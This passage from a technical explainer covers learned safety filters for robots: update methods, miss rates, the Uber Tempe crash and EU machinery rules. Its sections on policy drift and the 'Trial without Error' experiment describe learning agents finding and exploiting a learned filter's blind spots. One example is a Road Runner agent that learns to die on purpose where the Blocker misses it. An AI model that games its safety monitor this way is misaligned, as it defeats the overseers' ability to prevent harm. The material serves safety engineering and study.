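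If the updates converge, the resulting value function is safe for the new surroundings. This is a far stronger guarantee than a limit on average errors, but the developer must know the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbance, and the surroundings must stay the same while the updates converge. The grid also limits the method to robots with few state variables. Tonkens and colleagues updated functions of up to four variables while the robot was moving.

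The guarantee also doesn't protect the robot during the update. Suppose someone places a box 0.30 m deep against the wall while the cart is 0.80 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s. The cart is now 0.50 m from the box and must brake at once. Coasting for 0.1 seconds would take it to 0.60 m from the wall, where the old value is +0.20. The box lowers the margin there to +0.30, still above the old value, so the first update changes nothing. Each update accounts for another 0.1 seconds of motion, and the value turns negative only after about three updates. Tonkens and colleagues report two to five updates a second for their hardware, so this takes 0.6 to 1.5 seconds, but after coasting for only 0.05 seconds the cart can no longer stop in time.

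HJ-Patch and a cautious version of RefineCBF guarantee that no update increases the number of unsafe states the filter accepts. The robot may still be in one of those states when the change occurs.

Update speed decided the result in a simulation where a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. RefineCBF was too slow on that processor and needed a graphics processor to keep the robot safe. Recomputing the value from scratch led to collisions.

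The hardware tests used only RefineCBF and compared it with a version that received no information about the change:

| Change | Runs | With updates | Without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A block falls across a wheeled robot's path | 5 | Robot finds another route | Robot hits the block |
| A drone meets an obstacle hidden behind another | 10 | 10 successes | 10 collisions |
| A fan blows a drone sideways in a narrow passage | 10 | 9 successes | 10 failures |

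In all three tests, a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the researchers simulated its sensors, so the robot received accurate information about each change. For the fan, they had also measured the wind's limits beforehand. The tests show that an accurate warning can reach the value function in time, but not whether a robot could obtain that warning with its own sensors.

### Errors that give no warning

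The four methods react to different evidence, so they also miss different violations.

| Method | Signal | Guarantee | Misses that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Networks disagree about the next latent | A limit on false alarms in familiar runs | Dangers for which the networks agree on a wrong prediction |
| ACoFi | The learned value is lower than expected | A long-run limit on the share of such errors | Failures that the learned value doesn't register, and individual failures within the limit |
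| Cao and Bansal | The observation differs from the prediction | A limit on how often the error exceeds the search radius | Failures that begin before any error is visible, and brief errors that the quantile ignores |
| RefineCBF and HJ-Patch | Sensors report a changed obstacle, disturbance or motor limit | A safe value function after convergence, if the assumptions hold | Changes that no sensor reports, and violations during the update |

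The hardest case is a world model that is confidently wrong and makes no visible error until failure is certain. An example is the cart whose real brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of the simulated 5. While it coasts from 0.85 to 0.65 and then to 0.45 m, every prediction is correct, because coasting doesn't use the brakes. UNISafe's networks all learned from the same simulated braking, so their predictions agree. ACoFi records no unexpected drop in value, and Cao and Bansal's filter measures no prediction error.

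The first prediction error appears after a tenth of a second of full braking. The model predicted a speed of 1.5 m/s, but the cart is moving at 1.6 m/s. It is now 0.27 m from the wall and needs 0.32 m to stop. All three methods could make the filter stricter at this point, but that would not help because the brakes are already fully on.

A developer using RefineCBF could have prevented this crash by allowing in advance for a disturbance that weakens the brakes by up to 1 m/s². The edge of the unsafe set at 2 m/s would then already have been at 0.50 m, but a cart with good brakes would also have had to stop earlier.

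A harmless test could also reveal the error. If the cart brakes for a tenth of a second on an open floor, its speed falls from 2 to 1.6 m/s, which gives a deceleration of 4 m/s². The developer can correct the simulator with this number just as well as with a record of the crash. The same test would barely change an adaptive radius. With a 20% target, the radius roughly follows the 80th percentile of past errors, which one large error among 20 accurate predictions hardly affects.

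Some properties are hard to test without risking the failure itself. A gripper may hold a wet glass just firmly enough while the arm moves slowly, so every prediction is accurate. When the arm speeds up and the glass slips, the first prediction error may come too late for any backup policy to save it.

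## What are the risks of relying on a filter that misses violations?

Even a filter with a low miss rate will let failures through if the robot meets enough unsafe situations. Suppose the true miss rate is 0.84%, the figure Ahmed and Begum report for TAIL-Safe, which comes from simulation and may rest on a single missed run. If a robot meets 100 independent unsafe situations, the chance of at least one miss is

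1 − (1 − 0.0084)¹⁰⁰ = 57%

The chance of at least one miss passes 50% after 83 situations and 95% after 356. These estimates are very uncertain. Across the 95% interval for the miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in 100 situations ranges from 2% to 99%.

The risk depends on the number of unsafe situations, not the number of hours or decisions. A robot whose nominal policy proposes one unsafe action a day reaches 100 such situations in a little over three months. At one an hour, it reaches 100 in about four days.

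### Misses that come together

The 57% figure depends on misses being independent, but a filter that misjudges an object once will probably misjudge it again. Suppose the 100 encounters fall into groups, and the filter makes the same decision for every encounter in a group.

| 100 unsafe encounters | Chance of at least one miss | Average number of misses if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different situations | 57% | 1.5 |
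| 10 situations, each met 10 times | 8% | 10 |
| One situation, met 100 times | 0.84% | 100 |

The expected number of misses is 0.84 in every row. Correlation makes it more likely that there will be no misses, but when misses do occur, there tend to be more of them. If 1,000 robots share a filter that misjudges a new type of wineglass, the first broken glass is a useful warning, provided someone can stop the other robots from picking up that type. When misses are independent, one failure gives little information about where the next will occur.

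Repeated proposals also raise the risk. After a refusal, the nominal policy often proposes nearly the same action again, and at 20 decisions a second it makes 100 proposals in five seconds. If sensor noise made every decision independent, an unsafe action would have a 57% chance of getting through in that time. Successive decisions are far from independent, so the true chance is lower, but an unsafe action whose score stays near the threshold still has many chances to get through. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the backup policy in control for a minimum time after each refusal.

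### Can training push a policy toward the misses?

These calculations treat the nominal policy as fixed. If the policy is still learning behind the filter, the unsafe actions it proposes can shift toward those the filter misses. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more frequent, and an unsafe shortcut earns extra reward only if the filter accepts it. It may then earn more than any safe action.

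Suppose a policy starts by proposing unsafe actions equally often in 1,000 situations, and the filter misses 8 of them, a miss rate of 0.8%. Training then makes the 992 refused proposals ten times rarer and the 8 accepted ones 50 times more frequent. The new miss rate is

(8 × 50) / (8 × 50 + 992 × 0.1) = 80%

The filter is exactly the same as before, so a test carried out before the policy's training would give no hint of the change.

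This drift occurs only if the policy encounters a missed action during training and gains from it. If a violation ends the run, the policy loses all later reward, so training usually discourages violations. The gain can also exist only in simulation. Suppose a developer trains a policy to move the cart as quickly as possible, in the same simulator that produced the filter. The policy learns to coast until the filter intervenes, which is safe with the simulated brakes, so the training log shows no violations. On the real cart, which has weaker brakes, this policy enters the falsely safe band far more often than a cautious one would.

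### The agent that got past its blocker

An early experiment with video games produced this kind of drift. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, the person blocked every action that would have led to an outcome the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting more false alarms. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

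| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

In Pong, the Blocker stopped even an agent that the researchers had rewarded for causing the catastrophe. But the forbidden zone was a single strip of the screen, so the Blocker had little to learn.

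Road Runner was harder because an agent that died at the right moment could replay part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed the danger, presumably because this part of the screen looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

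Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

The experiment also tested whether an agent could learn to do without the filter. Agents that were penalized heavily for each catastrophe but never blocked did not stop causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Lipton and colleagues had described this forgetting in 2016. A policy that has behaved well behind a filter for a long time may therefore still depend on it.

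The Blocker learned from human decisions, not from a safety value function, and the agent could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. The experiment shows that a learning agent can find and exploit a learned filter's misses, but not how often a robot would do so.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) define a perfect filter as one that outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. They prove that a policy trained behind such a filter never enters the failure set, and that the best policy that can be learned this way performs as well as the best safe policy.

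The proof compares two ways of choosing an action. In the equation below, φ(s, a) is the action that the filter outputs when the policy proposes a, r is the task reward, and W is the expected future reward:

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ W(s′) } = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ W(s′) }

The two sides are equal because a perfect filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The policy can therefore maximize reward without accounting for safety.

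If a filter misses some unsafe actions, the policy maximises reward over those actions as well as the safe ones the filter allows. Whenever a missed action earns more reward than every safe one, the best policy behind the filter is unsafe. False alarms, by contrast, remove safe actions that might have earned more.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot that either drove past four pillars to a goal or circled inside a square wall. Both filters used the same kind of learned backup policy. The value-based filter relied on a learned safety value. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepted the action only if the robot stopped safely.

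The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, about 1.25 million steps in total. The value-based filter allowed some, but two standard methods without a filter had more. The violation totals appear only in a chart. With either filter, the robot performed at least as well as with the unfiltered methods.

A rollout avoids errors in the learned value because it simulates what the backup policy will do. In this experiment, the rollout also had an exact model, since the robot being protected was simulated. For the real cart, a rollout that assumes brakes of 5 m/s² would let the cart coast into the same failure as the learned value would. The experiment therefore supports using rollouts to avoid approximation errors, but it does not show that they address the sim-to-real gap.

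It is also a mild test of drift, because a violation ended the run and the policy therefore gained little from exploiting a miss. The researchers also chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best combination of reward and violations, which a developer can't do on a robot whose violations are dangerous.

### Policies trained through a learned filter

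Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, trained policies through a filter that is itself a neural network and adds a correction to each proposed action. The network learns to minimise

‖executed action − proposed action‖² + λ × max{0, predicted harm + δ}

The predicted harm is a safety Q-function with its sign reversed, so positive values mean a violation. δ is a safety margin, and λ sets how much weight safety gets relative to leaving the action unchanged. The policy learns only from the task reward. The filter stays fixed during each policy update but keeps learning between updates from a large store of old and new experience.

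In the main test, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The run counts were calculated from the published safety rates.

| Simulated task | Runs with a violation, no filter | Runs with a violation, FAITH | FAITH's safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking near the protected area | 804 of 4,096 | 2 of 4,096 | 99.95% |
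| The same, with a push at the start | 3,214 of 4,096 | 596 of 4,096 | 85.45% |

These are failure rates for the whole system rather than miss rates, because some violations are unavoidable after a hard push, and nobody knows how many of the 596 were. A conventional filter that only limited the robot's walking velocity did nearly as well, with 2 violations in the first task and 634 in the second. FAITH's advantage in the first task was higher reward. It kept 97% of the unfiltered reward, compared with 86 to 90% for the conventional filter at equal safety.

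A robot that avoids violations in 99.95% of runs still poses a considerable risk over time. At 2 violations in 4,096 runs, it has a 39% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs.

Two simpler simulated tasks test drift more directly. Zhang and colleagues froze a finished filter and trained a policy through it. The safety rate was 99.98% for a point moving along a line and 100% for a car driving in a circle, so the policies found no important gap in the filters. The first task gave the policy an incentive to cross the safety boundary, because the point had to stay within distance 1 of the centre while its reward kept rising until distance 2. But its state is only a position and a speed, so the filter could learn the boundary almost exactly.

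When the researchers weakened the filter in the same task by cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its value, the safety rate fell to 0.01% and the average reward rose. The weaker filter allowed small violations to keep its corrections smaller, and a policy trained through it crossed the boundary in almost every run. In the car task, the same change reduced the safety rate only to 95.3%. Weakening a filter can therefore make a few per cent of runs unsafe in one task and nearly all of them in another, depending on whether the reward lies on the unsafe side.

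Training the policy through the filter also improved safety. When the policy learned without accounting for the filter's corrections, the safety rate fell to 97.5% for the point and 98.4% for the car. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a policy fills the stored experience with unsafe proposals, which makes a good filter harder to learn. The filter also needed experience from runs under its backup policy. Without that experience, the point's safety rate averaged 83.9% and varied widely between training runs.

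For both simpler tasks, the researchers evaluated the safest of three late versions of each trained policy, so the results wouldn't show a brief lapse during training. They also ran FAITH on a real humanoid, using boxes in place of a person. These demonstrations show that the controller works on hardware, but the researchers reported no violation counts for them, so a safety rate can't be calculated.

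### People as the last layer of protection

Developers often expect a person to catch what the filter misses. That takes a great deal of attention. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed to label enough catastrophes as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about four and a half hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per example × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days. A person watching a good robot sees almost nothing go wrong, which makes the work slow and hard to do well.

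A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 illustrates the risk. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system used sensors to classify objects, predicted their paths and followed braking rules that engineers had written. It had no learned safety Q-function, but its designers had faced the same choice between false alarms and late responses. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

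| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | The classification alternates between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system predicts a collision, and a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
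| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. These flaws delayed its response by more than four seconds.

The company had introduced the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The suppression gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the suppression began. By the time it ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit of 0.71 g, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

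The car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the suppression began. Braking at 0.71 g from that moment would not have stopped the car in time, but at best would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A scoring rule that accepts any alarm before the failure would still count this as a catch.

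The operator was supposed to be the main protection in an emergency, but she spent 34% of the driving time looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

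But the NTSB report also treats the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Someone supervising a filter with fewer misses may therefore pay less attention, so the filter and the supervisor are not independent layers of protection. If a supervisor looks away a third of the time, about a third of the misses that need an instant response will get no response, however skilled the supervisor is.

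The company had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

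After the crash, the company phased out the braking suppression, kept Volvo's system active, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away. The NTSB described the camera monitoring and the second operator as a first step toward fixing the company's poor oversight.

Some robot developers are now automating more of the supervisor's work. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a learned agent that decides when to interrupt a robot in training, what correction to make and when to return control. A person remains as an external safety backstop. This saves labour, but a person who almost never needs to step in is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe.

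### Failures per hour

Industrial machines have long relied on protective functions such as emergency stops and light curtains, and safety standards limit how often these may fail. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, grades them in performance levels from a to e. Level d allows an average of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 1 to 10 million hours. IEC 61508, a more general standard, sets the same range for its safety integrity level 2 when a function is in frequent or continuous use.

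Suppose a robot meets one unsafe situation an hour and its filter misses 0.84% of them:

1 per hour × 0.0084 = 8.4 × 10⁻³ misses per hour

That is one miss every 119 hours, a rate 8,400 times the upper limit of level d, but the two figures measure different things. The limits in the standards concern equipment that stops working, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. A filter can miss a violation while every component works as built. The standards deal with design errors, including software errors, mainly through requirements on how engineers develop and test a system. A filter's miss rate alone therefore can't show whether it meets level d.

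IEC 61508 also has a second scale, which is closer to a miss rate. It limits the average probability of failure per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Level 2 covers 10⁻³ to 10⁻², which includes a miss rate of 0.84%. With one unsafe situation a year, the misses would average 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is also just inside the hourly limit. The same filter could be adequate as a rarely needed backup but far too weak as the only protection for a robot that needs it every hour. Making the nominal policy safer reduces the number of misses, as does improving the filter.

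Another way to close the gap is to add a protective layer that works differently, such as a laser scanner with its own connection to the brakes. If the scanner fails to prevent a collision in 1 of 10,000 unsafe situations, independently of the filter, both fail together at a rate of

8.4 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the scanner and the filter fail independently. If they share a weakness that makes the scanner fail in just 1% of the situations the filter misses, the rate is about 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times higher.

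Such a weakness can be hard to notice. Suppose the cart should need 0.40 m to stop from 2 m/s, so engineers add a 5 cm allowance and set its scanner to brake 0.45 m from the wall. The scanner shares no sensor or software with the filter, but the real brakes need 0.50 m, so the cart hits the wall whichever system triggers them. A scanner set to 0.55 m after a braking test on the real cart would prevent the crash even if the filter missed it, so the protection depends on the separate measurement as much as on the separate device.

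### Updating a filter under EU machinery rules

A filter that learns from its failures also raises a legal question, because approval normally applies to a product that no longer changes. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, due to apply from 20 January 2027, addresses safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The following points describe the regulation as adopted in 2023, and a manufacturer would have to check them against any later amendments.

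The regulation requires an independent body to assess these components, so the manufacturer can't simply declare that they comply. A machine with such a system built in needs the same assessment, but only for that system. The rule covers systems that perform a safety function, so it would apply to a filter that protects people but probably not to one that only keeps sweets from spilling.

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the system's behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must make available for one year after collection. These records would help engineers reconstruct how the filter missed a violation.

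The text doesn't specify whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stays fixed after factory training. The phrase most clearly fits a filter that keeps adjusting its own safety function on the robot. A filter that engineers retrain after failures and send out as a software update is an intermediate case, since each version is fixed while it runs.

An update can mean that compliance has to be reassessed. A manufacturer with an approved design must tell the assessment body about any change that could affect the design's compliance and get further approval for it. The regulation also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires additional protective measures. Whoever makes such a change, including the robot's owner, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part.

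Retraining on a few crashes could increase a risk in this sense if the filter gets better at those cases but worse at others it used to catch. A manufacturer can prepare for this by describing in the original application the kinds of updates it will make and the tests each new version must pass, including a fixed set of violations that earlier versions caught. An emergency correction is easier to defend if it only makes the filter stricter, for instance by raising the threshold or lowering the robot's top speed until the retrained version has passed its tests. The manufacturer still has to check that stopping is safe, because a robot that halts while holding a heavy load over someone's hand leaves that person in danger.
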